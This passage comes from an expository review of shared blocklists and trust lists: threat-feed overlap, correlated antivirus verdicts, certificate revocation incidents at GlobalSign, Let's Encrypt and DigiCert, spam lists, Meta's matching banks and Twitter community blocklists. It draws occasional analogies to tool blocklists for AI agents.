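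Li, Dunn and colleagues could check the coverage of scan feeds directly with a network telescope, a block of more than 16 million mostly unused addresses. Little ordinary traffic goes to these addresses, so a machine that contacts many of them is probably scanning. The telescope recorded 20.7 million scanning addresses in three months, and all the scan feeds together had listed fewer than 2% of them. Even among the machines that scanned more than 10,000 of the telescope's addresses in a day, the feeds had listed only about 10%. But the telescope had also recorded 85% of the feeds' entries, so the feeds were mostly right about the machines they listed.

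Even expensive threat feeds seem to overlap very little. *A different cup of TI?* (Bouwman, Griffioen and colleagues, 2020) compared two leading commercial vendors in a market where subscriptions cost roughly $100,000 to $650,000 a year. The licences forbid sharing the data with researchers, but one author analysed it while interning at a customer of both vendors. Both vendors claimed to track the same 22 groups of attackers. Their data on these groups overlapped by an average of 2.8% for internet addresses, 4.0% for domain names and 2.5% for files.

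A simple model turns this overlap into an estimate of coverage. Suppose each vendor independently finds a share c of everything a group uses. Both vendors find c² of it, and at least one finds 2c − c², so the overlap as a share of their combined entries is

c² / (2c − c²) = c / (2 − c)

An overlap of 4% gives c = 0.077, so each vendor finds less than 8% of the domain names. The true share would be lower if both vendors mainly notice the same conspicuous attacks, and higher if their customers face different attacks.

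For the few entries that both vendors had, the second vendor was on average more than a month behind the first. This average comes from only 44 entries over six years.

### Corroboration or copying

When feeds do overlap, it's hard to tell why. About 93% of the addresses in Dangerrulez, a small feed of password-guessing machines, also appeared in a much larger feed from Badips, which collects reports from users. Badips had listed 88% of the shared addresses first. Dangerrulez may have copied them, or Badips may have listed them sooner because it has many reporters. Li, Dunn and colleagues point out that shared entries can come partly from copying and partly from a feed's own observations, and their hourly data can't separate the two.

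Bouwman and colleagues found a similar pair among the free feeds they used for comparison. AlienVault's list contained 83% of CINSscore's entries, and CINSscore's contained 78% of AlienVault's. Copying is the more likely explanation, because AlienVault's feed gathers entries from what its users read, and the researchers chose CINSscore partly because other free feeds often reuse it. But the overlap alone would look the same if both operators had observed the same attacks. A subscriber needs to know where each entry came from to tell corroboration from copying, but Li, Dunn and colleagues found that few vendors explain how they collect their data.

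Bouwman and colleagues also interviewed 14 security professionals who used paid feeds. The interviewees worried surprisingly little about missed threats. They preferred small, selective feeds because each false alarm took up an analyst's time, and one said that a commercial feed had "a negative value" for this reason. This qualifies the idea that operators hear mainly about missed threats. A false positive gives subscribers reason to complain when it raises an alarm that they must investigate, but not when software blocks silently.

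### Antivirus engines that move together

Copying is easier to study among antivirus engines because dozens of them scan the same files on VirusTotal. In *Measuring and Modeling the Label Dynamics of Online Anti-Malware Engines*, Zhu, Shi and colleagues (2020) took 14,423 Windows programs first uploaded on 31 August 2018 and had 65 engines rescan them daily for 13 months. This let them date each change of verdict to within about a day.

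They then grouped engines whose sequences of verdicts were very similar. *Rank-1 Similarity Matrix Decomposition For Modeling Changes in Antivirus Consensus Through Time* (2022), a later study of antivirus verdicts, reports that they found five such groups from the timing of changes. Timing is more revealing than agreement on a single day because two good engines will both flag well-known malware, but they are unlikely to keep changing their verdicts on the same files at the same time unless something links them.

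Zhu and colleagues used influence models to find engines that lead others, meaning that a second engine repeatedly switches to a verdict the first has already adopted. Most of the engines that earlier researchers had considered especially trustworthy were leaders. F-Secure was an exception and often followed other engines. In a smaller test with Android apps, however, F-Secure and three other followers became leaders, so an engine that leads on one type of file may follow on another.

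One engine may follow another without copying it, because, as Zhu and colleagues note, both may be reacting to an outside blocklist at different speeds. The 2022 study overstates their finding when it credits them with showing that copying is widespread in the industry. Kaspersky's planted detections and the Bredolab label are better evidence of copying because they show engines repeating a particular mistake.

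Some links between antivirus products, such as shared ownership and licensed engines, are publicly known. *MalDICT* (2023), a collection of malware datasets, identifies 11 products that use BitDefender's engine to varying degrees. If all 11 repeated a BitDefender mistake, that single mistake could satisfy a rule such as "malicious if ten engines agree", which is meant to require broad agreement. Some would not repeat it, since many combine BitDefender's engine with their own technology.

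Researchers have relied heavily on such counts. Zhu and colleagues surveyed 115 papers that used VirusTotal and found that 50 treated a file as malicious if a single engine flagged it, while 15 required at least five engines. They recommend giving less weight to engines whose verdicts are correlated. *ClarAVy* (2025), a tool that combines antivirus labels, counts matching labels from related products as one vote, which removes duplicates that come from known business ties. But *ClarAVy* and *MalDICT* both mention other correlations whose causes are poorly understood, and merging related products would not remove those.

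Engines can also make the same mistake because of something in the file itself. Zhu and colleagues tested this with 356 files whose status they knew, including 120 disguised versions of ransomware (malware that encrypts a victim's files for ransom) and 80 harmless programs that they had disguised with the same tools. Companies often disguise legitimate software this way to protect it against copying. A threshold of between 2 and 15 engines worked well when the harmless files were ordinary ones, but when they were disguised, it was hard to find any threshold at which more than 90% of flagged files were malicious without missing half the malware. Counting related engines as one would not fix this, because the shared cause is in the file.

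Counts also depend on the day they are taken. More than half of all verdict changes reversed the next day. On one day in early 2019, CrowdStrike's engine briefly changed its verdict on 3,739 of the files. A list that copied its verdicts that day and never refreshed them would have kept thousands of temporary verdicts. Of the 115 papers, 104 used verdicts from only one point in time.

Zhu and colleagues measured the correlations between VirusTotal's engines mainly on Windows programs. ClawHub uses VirusTotal, but the Android results suggest that the engines may group differently on its skills, which consist largely of written instructions.

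### What observation misses

None of these studies had an agreed list of harmless and harmful entries to compare with. Popular websites, a network telescope and SpamAssassin served as substitutes, but each covers only some kinds of error. Zhu and colleagues built their own test files, but these were a narrow sample because all the malware came from four ransomware programs. Bouwman and colleagues suspect that commercial vendors don't know how well they track attackers either. Jin, Kim and colleagues note in *Sharing cyber threat intelligence* that few studies have measured how well shared threat data helps to stop attacks.

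Blocked parties are also largely absent from the data. Ramanathan and colleagues asked network operators about wrongful blocking, not the people whom the operators had blocked. A mail server that refuses a connection never receives the message, so nobody can later check whether it was legitimate. Sinha and colleagues could check only because the university's servers had accepted the mail. The rejection notices that Li, Lu and colleagues obtained from Coremail are unusual because they come from the sender's side, but they record only that a server refused a message, not whether the refusal was correct.

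For agents the gap could be even wider, because a blocked tool's developer gets no rejection notice. Li, Dunn and colleagues suggest that a company could record all traffic on its network, investigate every incident and test a feed against the results. An organisation that runs many agents could similarly test a random sample of blocked tools in isolation, where a malicious one could do little harm.

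## Incident reports on certificate revocation and other central lists

Outside researchers often can't tell which entries on a list are wrong, but sometimes the operator discovers an error and has to explain it. Companies that issue security certificates for websites must report their mistakes publicly, usually on a site run by Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, where competitors and volunteers question them. These reports record how one company's error or decision affected everyone who relied on it, and for how long.

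### How an authority revokes a certificate

A website's certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to the site's domain name. A certificate authority signs it after checking that the applicant controls the domain. Browsers and operating systems come with root certificates from authorities that the software's makers have approved. Authorities use the roots to sign intermediate certificates, and use the intermediates to sign the certificates of websites. If a browser stops trusting an intermediate, it rejects every website whose certificate depends on it.

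When a private key leaks, or an authority discovers that it issued a certificate improperly, it has to revoke the certificate before the expiry date. The news travels in several steps:

1. The authority marks the certificate as revoked in its own records.
2. It adds the serial number to a certificate revocation list (CRL), a signed file that it republishes regularly.
3. If it also runs an online status service, using the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP), the service starts answering "revoked" when a browser asks about that certificate. Each answer carries a signature and an expiry date of its own.
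4. The browser or operating system stores the answer and reuses it until it expires.

Fastly's *GlobalSign TLS certificate revocation errors* (2016) explains that most browsers don't download CRLs during a visit because the lists can be large. Chrome uses a short extract that Google compiles from the certificate authorities' lists. An OCSP answer is small, but requesting it delays the page and lets the authority see which site the person is visiting. A website can avoid both problems by fetching the signed answer itself and sending it with the certificate, which is called stapling.

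Browser makers also have to decide what the browser does when a revocation query gets no answer. If it refuses the connection, an outage at the certificate authority takes every site the authority certified offline. If it accepts the connection, as most browsers do, the sites keep working, but an attacker who can intercept a person's traffic can also block the query. Helme (2020) calls revocation "totally broken" against such an attacker, although it still works for people who are not under attack. A mistaken revocation therefore still shuts out ordinary visitors, even though a genuine one can fail to stop the attacker it was meant to stop. Agents that consult a trust service before they use a tool face the same choice when the service is down.

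For years, many browsers didn't check whether certificates had been revoked. Liu, Tome and colleagues (2015), in *An End-to-End Measurement of Certificate Revocation in the Web's PKI*, collected certificates from 74 scans of the internet and found that authorities had revoked 8% of the certificates that websites were serving. The scans covered the months after the discovery of Heartbleed, a bug that could leak private keys, so the share was probably higher than usual. Although the authorities had published correct warnings, browsers on iPhones and Android phones never checked for them, and Chrome's extract of the revocation lists contained well under 1% of all revoked certificates.

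### GlobalSign's error of October 2016

In October 2016, browsers that checked whether certificates had been revoked had errors. GlobalSign, a large certificate authority, had two roots linked by a cross-certificate, which lets software that trusts one root also trust the other. GlobalSign revoked the cross-certificate as part of a planned cleanup. The certificate revocation list (CRL) recorded the revocation correctly and caused no errors for almost a week.

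Then GlobalSign's OCSP service began to use the revocation too. According to a GlobalSign statement quoted in Dark Reading's *Thousands of secure websites dubbed insecure due to cert error*, the service ran on another company's software, which treated the revocation as an instruction to mark other subordinate authorities as bad. Some browsers then treated several of GlobalSign's intermediate certificates as revoked and rejected the websites whose certificates depended on them. GlobalSign's own system had turned one correct revocation into several false ones, with no deception like the forged key Böck later used to fool Symantec.

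| Date in 2016 | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 7 October | GlobalSign revokes the cross-certificate and publishes the CRL |
| 13 October, about 11:10 GMT | Visitors start to see "revoked" errors on valid websites |
| Later on 13 October | GlobalSign corrects its OCSP database and clears its own caches |
| 13 to 17 October | Wrong answers remain on some visitors' computers |
| 17 October | The last wrong answers expire |

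The errors outlasted the correction because each OCSP response was valid for four days. Someone who received a wrong response just before GlobalSign fixed the database could keep it until 17 October, while a new visitor to the same site had no trouble. Content delivery networks also served old responses from their caches for a time. Infosecurity Magazine's *Certificate Snafu Forces Global Sites Offline* reproduced a statement in which GlobalSign acknowledged that many people lacked the knowledge or permission to clear the cache on their own machines.

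Fastly, a content delivery network whose customers used GlobalSign certificates, got around the caches by offering customers new certificates from an intermediate that the error had not affected. Browsers accepted these because the stored answers applied only to the old certificates. This resembles whitewashing, where a participant escapes a bad record by taking a new name, except that the websites' bad record was false. Fastly couldn't switch everyone automatically because some customers' apps accept only certificates they already know. Its own status page also used a GlobalSign certificate, so some people who needed an explanation may have been unable to open it.

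On the day of the error, Mathews (2016), in *GlobalSign SSL certificate incorrectly showing "revoked"*, warned other network operators that sites with GlobalSign certificates were "effectively offline", because most browsers offered no way past the error. Fastly, however, saw no notable fall in traffic across its customers. Both accounts can be right, because the error blocked sites only for users whose browsers checked revocation status and received a wrong answer. Other browsers' failure to check, which Liu and colleagues had criticised a year earlier, limited the harm.

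Long cache times can also shield subscribers from a brief failure at the source, but they prolong any error that gets into the cache. On 23 August 2018, a configuration change at Let's Encrypt, the largest certificate authority, caused 90% of the OCSP queries that reached its own servers to return an "unauthorized" error. Let's Encrypt's *2018.08.23 OCSP Responder Incident* (2018) reports that most answers already stored in its content delivery network were unaffected. Staff reversed the change after an hour and 46 minutes, but the network may have kept serving some of the bad answers after that.

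They also make an incident look shorter in the operator's account than it was for users. GlobalSign's *Certificate Validation Issue* (2024) lists another OCSP fault, in November 2024, as resolved 45 minutes after the first notice. In 2016, the wrong answers lasted for days after GlobalSign corrected its database.

The assumption behind the 2016 error later led to wrongful revocations at the Chinese authority SHECA. In March 2024 SHECA launched management software that automatically revoked every certificate authority below one whose certificate was revoked. According to SHECA (2026), the company later wrongly revoked six intermediate authorities as a result. These revocations were real, whereas GlobalSign's intermediates had only appeared to be revoked, and all six authorities had to stop issuing certificates. The same mistake could occur with a blocklist for agents if an entry against one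 tool automatically extended to everything its developer had published.

### Moving the check into the browser

Let's Encrypt shut down its OCSP service in August 2025, mainly to protect privacy, and now publishes revocation information only through CRLs. The service answered about 340 billion queries a month at its peak. APNIC's *Revocation of X.509 certificates* (2026) calls the recent changes at Let's Encrypt and in industry rules fundamental to how people use and trust certificates.

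Firefox has replaced most online checks with CRLite, which Mozilla introduced on desktop computers in April 2025. Mozilla gathers the authorities' CRLs, compresses them and sends the result to every browser, with frequent updates. The browser can then check a certificate locally, so an attacker has no query to block and the authority doesn't learn which sites people visit.

Compressing a list this heavily would normally create false positives. A compact filter can recognise every revoked certificate, but it will also match some valid ones by chance. If it matched 1% of 100 million valid certificates, browsers would reject a million websites' certificates by mistake. The original design of CRLite removes these errors in stages:

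1. The first filter stores all revoked certificates.
2. Mozilla runs every known valid certificate through it and stores the wrongly matched ones in a second filter.
3. The second filter matches a few revoked certificates by chance, so a third filter stores those. The process continues until no errors remain.

Firefox now uses a more compact structure that is just as exact. The method works because authorities record the certificates they issue in public logs, so Mozilla can test its filters against nearly all of them in advance. The filters are exact in the sense that they match the authorities' lists, so if an authority revokes a certificate by mistake, CRLite will send that error to every copy of Firefox.

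Certificates that expire quickly need less revocation, and any device with a working clock can enforce an expiry date without fetching a list. The CA/Browser Forum, in which certificate authorities and browser makers agree on rules, decided in April 2025 to shorten the maximum lifetime from 398 days to 200 in March 2026, 100 in March 2027 and 47 in March 2029. Let's Encrypt offers certificates that last about six days, and the rules don't require authorities to revoke these.

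The idea was controversial for years. The forum debated an exemption for short-lived certificates in 2015, and in *Ballot 153* Hall (2015) cited the study by Liu and colleagues as a reason to improve browsers' checks. Short lifetimes also make customers more dependent on the certificate authority. If it couldn't issue certificates for a week, customers with six-day certificates would go offline. A registry of agent tools that replaced its blocklist with weekly approvals would face the same risk.

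### Let's Encrypt's three million certificates

The GlobalSign revocations were false. Authorities have also revoked huge numbers of certificates correctly under the rules, after finding faults in their own checks. Almost none of the websites had done anything wrong, and few of the certificates posed any danger.

Under the forum's Baseline Requirements, an authority must revoke improperly issued certificates within 24 hours or five days, depending on the fault. An authority must also check a DNS record called CAA, in which a domain's owner can name the authorities that may issue certificates for it. Let's Encrypt had to repeat this check if more than eight hours had passed since the first one. In *Let's Encrypt*, an incident report filed with Mozilla, jsha (2020) explains that a programming error broke the repeat check for certificates that covered several domains. If ten domains needed rechecking,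 the software checked one of them ten times.

On 18 February 2020, a user reported a symptom of a bug in Let's Encrypt's software, and another user suspected that the software was skipping checks. Staff looked at the logs and concluded that only the error messages were wrong. On 29 February, an engineer who was fixing the messages found the real bug, and Let's Encrypt stopped issuing certificates two minutes after confirming the bug. By then, 3,048,289 certificates were affected, about 2.6% of those in use.

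Hardly any of the certificates were likely to be dangerous. Only 445, about one in 6,850, included a domain whose CAA record now forbade Let's Encrypt to issue certificates for it. Even those domains might have allowed it when the certificates were issued.

Let's Encrypt asked Mozilla for an exemption. Mozilla replied that it does not grant any, and that each certificate authority must weigh the harm of revoking against the risk of missing the deadline. Let's Encrypt then revoked 1,711,396 certificates by the 5 March deadline, or 56% of those affected, and left the rest unrevoked. According to Let's Encrypt's *2020.02.29 CAA Rechecking Bug* (2020), subscribers had replaced more than 1.7 million certificates in less than 48 hours.

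The remaining 1,336,893 certificates included many that websites were still using. In a second report, titled *Let's Encrypt*, jaas argued that revoking them would have weakened security for everyone. Visitors who saw the error would have looked for a way around it. The top Google result for Firefox's error message gave instructions for switching off revocation checks, and few people would have switched them back on. So many false alarms would also have led people to ignore other warnings, including those about real attacks.

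Let's Encrypt kept revoking certificates as their owners replaced them. On 27 April, 327,352 remained, whereas it would have expected 604,812 if certificates had only expired. None remained after 29 May. The certificates' 90-day lifetimes limited the delay more than one-year lifetimes would have.

### DigiCert and the restraining order

DigiCert, another large authority, faced a similar problem in July 2024 and had 24 hours to revoke the affected certificates. One way to prove control of a domain is to create a subdomain whose name is a random code supplied by the authority. The code has to begin with an underscore, which names of ordinary websites can't contain. Since August 2019, one path through DigiCert's software had neither added the underscore nor checked for it. DigiCert (2024) reported that the error affected 0.4% of domain validations.

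A random code of this length would match an existing subdomain by accident less than once in 10⁴⁵ tries. A deliberate attack is more realistic. On services that let users choose their own subdomains, a user could choose the random code as a name and obtain a certificate for the service's entire domain. The underscore prevents this on most such services, because they don't allow names that begin with one.

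The fault affected 83,267 website certificates held by 6,807 customers (heise, *DigiCert*). Most of the times below come from Rowley (2024), *DigiCert*, the company's report to Mozilla on the delay.

| Time (UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 29 July 2024, 02:17 | DigiCert files its first incident report |
| 29 July, 22:36 | It tells customers that it will revoke their certificates within 24 hours |
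| 30 July, 18:50 | A court in Utah forbids it to revoke the certificates of one customer, Alegeus |
| 30 July, 19:52 | DigiCert decides to delay revocation by up to 120 hours |
| 1 August | It stops trying to judge individual requests and delays almost all revocations |
| 3 August, 20:47 | It reports that it has revoked all 83,267 certificates |

Alegeus, which runs benefits accounts for US employers, argued that people would lose access to their healthcare accounts and that DigiCert had broken its contract. The court issued a temporary restraining order about an hour after Alegeus applied, before DigiCert could respond. Such orders keep things as they are until a judge can hear both sides. This one was limited to seven days, and the two companies jointly asked the court to lift it once Alegeus had replaced its certificates.

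The order covered only 72 certificates, fewer than one in a thousand. Most of the delay came from DigiCert's separate decision, after talks with browser makers, to give customers extra time in exceptional circumstances. It had previously refused every request for more time. When customers learned that exceptions were possible, so many claimed one that staff could not identify the serious cases in time. DigiCert therefore postponed nearly all the revocations and never established how many of the claims had merit.

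Some customers hadn't seen the warning, and others took the email for a phishing attempt. Even customers with automated systems sometimes needed more than a day. A German telecommunications company scheduled extra weekend shifts to replace several thousand certificates, according to heise.

### The dispute over strict deadlines

Supporters of strict deadlines argue that authorities have the wrong incentives to judge exceptions. Customers pay for certificates and complain when they stop working, while the visitors whom revocation protects have no contract with the authority and usually don't know that it exists. With blocklists, the outsider is the listed party, which also has little influence. No one represented visitors in the Alegeus case. The CA/Browser Forum's *Dealing with Temporary Restraining Orders* (2025) notes that the court hadn't seen all the contract documents and that the industry's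 rules require customers to accept immediate revocation, although Alegeus had called the deadline "self-imposed".

Browser makers can punish certificate authorities that put customers first. *Health Industry Company Sues to Prevent Certificate Revocation* (2024), a blog post from the week of the dispute, notes that Google had announced a month earlier that Chrome would stop trusting another authority, Entrust, and that many of Entrust's failures involved late revocation. Regularly revoking certificates over harmless faults may also prepare authorities for a serious one, such as another Heartbleed.

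On the other hand, the faulty certificates posed only a tiny risk, while revoking them was certain to cause disruption. DigiCert (2024) said on its status page that some operators of critical infrastructure could not replace their certificates in time without interrupting important services. Chrome's representatives agreed that these customers faced difficulties but refused to approve a delay. A deadline also does little if certificate authorities miss it whenever meeting it would be disruptive, as Let's Encrypt and DigiCert both did.

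The DigiCert case suggests that granting exceptions during an emergency is a poor compromise, because assessing them takes longer than the deadline allows. But stricter enforcement wouldn't make customers respond any faster. One participant in the discussion under Rowley's report proposed revoking without warning, so that nobody would have time to go to court. This would have prevented the lawsuit, but it would also have caused the outages that Alegeus feared.

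A Chrome representative suggested a less disruptive remedy, in which domain owners could prove their control in three different ways when they apply. If one method later proved faulty, the other two would still support the certificate, and the authority wouldn't have to revoke it. DigiCert liked the idea but did not commit to it. Blocklist operators could apply the same principle by storing the evidence for each entry. If one detector failed, they would then remove only the entries that depended on it. Lewis and Sergeant's advice to delete everything a faulty detector produced is easier to follow on a blocklist than on a list of approvals, because deleting a blocklist entry restores access while deleting an approval removes it.

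Mozilla's March 2025 policy, summarised by Wilson (2025) in *March 2025 Mozilla News*, requires certificate authorities to prepare for mass revocation and to have contracts that oblige customers to cooperate with revocation deadlines. An early draft would have required each authority to revoke 30 randomly chosen certificates every year as a test. In *MRSP 3.0*, a discussion of the draft, one authority objected that its contracts allowed revocation for security or compliance but not for practice. CA/Browser Forum (2025) then proposed requiring all authorities to test their mass revocation plans every year.

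Let's Encrypt (2026) ran its annual drill on a test system and revoked no certificates that real websites were using. The drill included ARI, a signal that prompts a website's software to renew its certificate immediately. Let's Encrypt first proposed ARI in response to the 2020 incident. A drill on a test system can show that the authority can send the signal and revoke certificates in bulk, but not whether customers would replace theirs in time, which was the main obstacle in both 2020 and 2024.

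### Mass revocations since 2025

In 2025 Microsoft reported that it had failed to revoke faulty certificates within five days, and critics asked why it expected browsers to keep trusting it after what had happened to Entrust. In April 2026 the certificate authority SSL.com revoked certificates because a supplier's component had checked domains incorrectly. *Compliance Update* (2026) calls this a policy breach, not a security issue.

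In July 2026, HARICA, a Greek authority that supplies certificates to European universities, had to revoke all the server certificates it had issued through one programme over almost four months. *Information on HARICA Incidents* (2026), a notice from the Czech research network CESNET, warned administrators that these included certificates they had just renewed because of an earlier HARICA incident. The replacements had to be revoked because they came from the same faulty source.

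These reports show that one fault can invalidate thousands or millions of entries, and they give precise times for the repairs. They can't show how often such faults occur. Certificate authorities have to report their faults, but operators of threat feeds and blocklists generally don't, so comparing published incidents would make certificates look unusually unreliable. An increase in reports after 2024 could also mean that browser makers had become stricter.

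### A false alarm about root certificates

On 30 April 2026, an update caused Microsoft Defender, the antivirus software built into Windows, to identify two of DigiCert's genuine root certificates as a trojan. *Microsoft Defender mistakenly flags DigiCert Root Certificates as malware* (2026) lists them as DigiCert Assured ID Root CA and DigiCert Trusted Root G4.

Administrators told Underhill (2026), in *Microsoft Defender Bug Triggers False Malware Alerts for DigiCert Certificates*, that Defender had removed DigiCert root certificates from the Windows trust store on some computers. Windows may reject websites and signed programs that depend on a missing root certificate. DigiCert had revoked nothing and its own lists were correct throughout, but Microsoft, another central authority with control over the same computers, had overridden them through Defender.

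The false alarm probably stemmed from a real threat. DigiCert had recently revoked 60 certificates used for signing software, 33 of them only as a precaution. According to a DigiCert statement quoted in Neowin's *Microsoft Defender flagging Cerdigent trojan malware on Windows 11 Server PCs worldwide*, criminals had used some of the others to sign malware. Microsoft's new detection rule seems to have targeted these certificates but flagged the root certificates as well. However, Hanspal (2026), in *Microsoft Defender incorrectly flagged DigiCert root certificates as malware*, treats the misissued certificates as a separate event.

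Microsoft corrected the rule within days, and a further update was supposed to restore the missing certificates automatically. Computers with restricted updates needed manual checks. GlobalSign's cached answers expired on their own after four days, but a deleted certificate has to be restored. Similarly, if an agent uninstalled a tool because of a threat feed's warning, instead of suspending it, a later withdrawal of the warning would not bring the tool back.

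### Spam lists that closed by listing everyone

Some operators of central lists have deliberately blocked everyone. The spam list Osirusoft was under sustained denial-of-service attack in the summer of 2003, and in late August its operator gave up and set it to return "listed" for every query. Mail servers that rejected messages on a single match stopped accepting mail from anyone, while servers that only counted a match toward a spam score were more likely to let legitimate messages through.

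The Open Relay Database (ORDB), a list of mail servers that forwarded messages for strangers, closed in December 2006 and announced the closure. Many servers were still sending it queries in March 2008, when it too began to list every address.

Shutting the list down quietly failed because a mail server treats a missing answer much like a clean record. Messages kept arriving, so administrators had no sign that a list they relied on had shut down. Listing everyone alerted administrators at once, but the people whose mail bounced had no control over the server's settings. Later guidelines recommend gentler ways to close a list. Agents that ignore a missing answer from a threat feed could likewise go unprotected for months before anyone noticed.

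### One cartoon in a matching bank

In September 2020 a Facebook user in Colombia posted a cartoon that criticised police violence. The cartoon resembled the emblem of the national police and showed three officers beating a person on the ground. Sixteen months later Facebook's owner, Meta, removed the post automatically.

A human reviewer had mistakenly added the cartoon to one of Meta's matching banks, which are collections of digital fingerprints of banned images. Meta's software compares posts with these banks and can remove any match without further review. The reviewer's decision therefore applied to every copy of the cartoon, including posts that had been online for more than a year.

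The Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's decisions on content, ruled on the case in September 2022. It reported that 215 users had appealed against removals caused by this entry and that 98% had won. Meta restored those posts one at a time but did not correct the underlying error, leaving the image in the bank until the case reached the Board.

The 98% success rate of the appeals was overwhelming evidence against this entry in Meta's matching system. It doesn't measure the system's overall error rate, because the appeals concerned one image and the Board had selected the case for review. The Board recommended that Meta promptly reassess any entry whose removals lead to many successful appeals, and publish error rates for its matching banks.

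Operators of shared lists for agents could use the same signal if they recorded which entry caused each block and sent successful appeals to the list where the entry originated. They would probably receive far fewer appeals than Meta did, because developers of blocked tools usually get no notice.

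## Interviews and platform data on community block lists

Meta could settle the appeals over the police cartoon by comparing the image with its own rules, but people who share block lists often have no agreed rule to consult. A subscriber, a list's operator and a listed person may agree on what somebody wrote and still disagree about whether it was harassment.

### How shared lists worked on Twitter

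By default, anyone on Twitter (now X) could send a message to anyone else, and users had to block unwanted accounts one at a time. Geiger (2016) explains in *Bot-based collective blocklists in Twitter* why this failed against organised harassment. An abusive reply takes seconds to write, but the target has to deal with every one, and some prominent users directed tens of thousands of followers to a single account. From 2012, volunteers wrote programs that let many people share one blocklist. A subscriber gave the program access to their account, and it blocked everyone on the list, including people the operator added later.

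The first such program, The Block Bot, relied on a small group of moderators. Jhaver, Ghoshal and colleagues (2018), in *Online Harassment and Content Moderation*, report that two moderators had to agree before the bot blocked an account, but any one moderator could unblock it. The moderators sorted accounts into "nasty", "unpleasant" and "annoying", and subscribers chose how much to block.

Block Together, launched in August 2014, let any user share a blocklist. Its creator, Jacob Hoffman-Andrews, told Slate (2015) that the service did not compile lists of its own. Slate also asked about one private blocklist but could not find out where it came from.

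The software engineer Randi Harper created the Good Game Auto Blocker in 2014 in response to Gamergate, an online movement whose supporters said they wanted better ethics in games journalism. Many news articles described it as a hate group whose members threatened people and published their private details. At least at first, the autoblocker worked mostly by a fixed rule:

1. It started from a short list of prominent Gamergate supporters.
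2. It collected the names of all the accounts that followed them.
3. It listed any account that followed more than two of them.
4. It removed accounts that appeared on an allowlist of known false positives, which the operators updated periodically.

The autoblocker had more than 3,000 subscribers by mid-2015, according to Geiger. Jhaver and colleagues later counted 9,823 accounts on its list.

### What subscribers gained

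Jhaver and colleagues interviewed 14 people who subscribed to blocklists, and many said their experience of Twitter had improved. One, an academic, compared Gamergate to men's rights activism in a tweet and then received hundreds of tweets an hour for about a week, until he installed an autoblocker. Another found violent doctored pictures of herself and started taking antidepressants to cope with the harassment.

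Before shared lists, people facing abuse were usually advised to make their accounts private, which largely removed them from public discussion. Subscribers to the lists could keep speaking in public without reading the abuse. Some told Geiger or wrote publicly that they would otherwise have left Twitter. Staying on the platform mattered especially to transgender people who knew few other transgender people where they lived, and a Block Bot moderator said that several had told her they couldn't be online without the service. King (2015), in *Better Online Living through Content Moderation*, makes a similar case for people with post-traumatic stress disorder, who may need to avoid certain topics and people.

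False positives mattered little to these subscribers. One reasoned that blocking less than 1% of Twitter's users would hardly narrow the range of people he could hear from. When others noticed that the list had blocked someone they liked, they unblocked that person. An agent's owner might reason the same way about a blocked tool if plenty of other tools do the same job.

The interviews cannot measure how much abuse the lists stopped. People were more likely to keep using a list that suited them, and one subscriber said that harassers just made new accounts. Blocked accounts also still appeared in Twitter's search results, including hashtag searches. But targets of harassment are well placed to judge whether they got relief from it, and their reports are consistent.

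Shared lists also let users decide whom to block. The campaigner Jillian York told Ingram (2015) that the lists were much better than letting the company decide. Anyone who disagreed with a list could decline to subscribe, although this did not help the people on it.

### Guilt by association

The autoblocker treated following an account as a sign of supporting it. But reporters follow people they write about, and some companies follow back everyone who follows them, which is why an early version listed the fried chicken chain KFC. Jhaver and colleagues interviewed a man who had been harassed and who followed some of the ringleaders to get early warning of attacks. A rule like the autoblocker's could have listed him along with them.

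Such a listing did more damage when a respected organisation endorsed the list. In November 2014 the International Game Developers Association recommended the autoblocker as a way to block some of the worst harassers on Twitter. The list turned out to include the chairman of the association's Puerto Rico chapter, and the association withdrew its recommendation. A game designer on the list told Jhaver and colleagues that an association that was supposed to protect him had accused him instead.

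The autoblocker's rule showed only that an account followed at least three particular people. That might have been enough for a subscriber who wanted to avoid anyone interested in Gamergate. But the association's description made the same entry an accusation of harassment, for which the rule was very weak evidence. An employer who read the description would have had no reason to suspect that the evidence was so weak.

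During an attack, a program can apply a fixed rule to thousands of accounts faster than moderators can read them. The rule also applies to everyone equally. A Block Bot moderator thought subscribers might therefore consider rule-based lists more objective, but she expected human moderators to make fewer mistakes. Many interviewees complained about false positives on the autoblocker and none did about The Block Bot, which fits her view. However, the researchers had recruited the blocked users they interviewed from the autoblocker's list, so they were more likely to hear complaints about it.

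Services for agents could repeat the autoblocker's error by distrusting any agent that has contacted several blocked tools. Agents that test suspicious tools for a security company would be among the first flagged.

### What listed people could do

Jhaver and colleagues also interviewed 14 people whom the autoblocker had listed, and all of them considered the popular lists unfair. One had not posted on Twitter for years. Some could no longer read the pages of artists and public figures who subscribed to the lists, and a few said being listed had harmed them professionally. Others were indifferent, or thought anyone had the right to block them.

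People added to a community block list were not necessarily told. A blocked user who visited a subscriber's profile saw a notice of the block, but the notice did not name the list responsible. The Block Bot's moderators did not inform the people they listed, to avoid provoking them. One moderator acknowledged that people who did not know they had been listed by mistake could not ask for a correction.

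People who did know could appeal by sending the autoblocker's operators a link to their profile and an explanation. Two interviewees had asked to be removed from blocklists and received a refusal or no answer. One said the operators refused because she had retweeted two well-known figures, so they judged her appeal on the same kind of evidence as the listing. The Block Bot kept the tweets that had led to each decision and showed them to people who asked. Its moderators said this often persuaded people to drop their appeals.

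An account removed from one blocklist might still have been on others, because operators of new lists copied accounts from popular ones. Jhaver and colleagues call this "blocking contagion". A blogger complained that an influential user had blocked many transgender people over minor disagreements and then shared her personal list. Its subscribers, including contacts in the technology industry and well-known feminists, then blocked them too. One interviewed subscriber turned against blocklists after a similar episode, in which someone with a large following described a personal list as mostly "trolls" and men's rights activists.

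Jhaver and colleagues found the 14 listed people by selecting accounts that used Gamergate terms in at least 30% of their tweets, then approaching those that other such accounts mentioned most. The sample was therefore far from random. It included people who knew the controversy well but largely excluded those with the best claim to be false positives, such as someone who followed three Gamergate supporters and never wrote about the subject. The researchers also did not check whether any interviewees had harassed people. The interviews therefore show how listing affected people and how appeals could fail, but not the list's error rate.

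### One decision for everyone on a server

Mastodon is a social network that works somewhat like email. Each user has an account on one of thousands of independent servers, and people on different servers can follow and answer one another. Servers running Mastodon, Pleroma or other compatible software form the "fediverse". Each server's administrator sets its rules but cannot discipline anyone on another server. If another server's users cause trouble and their administrator does nothing, the main remedy is to block the entire server, which is called defederation.

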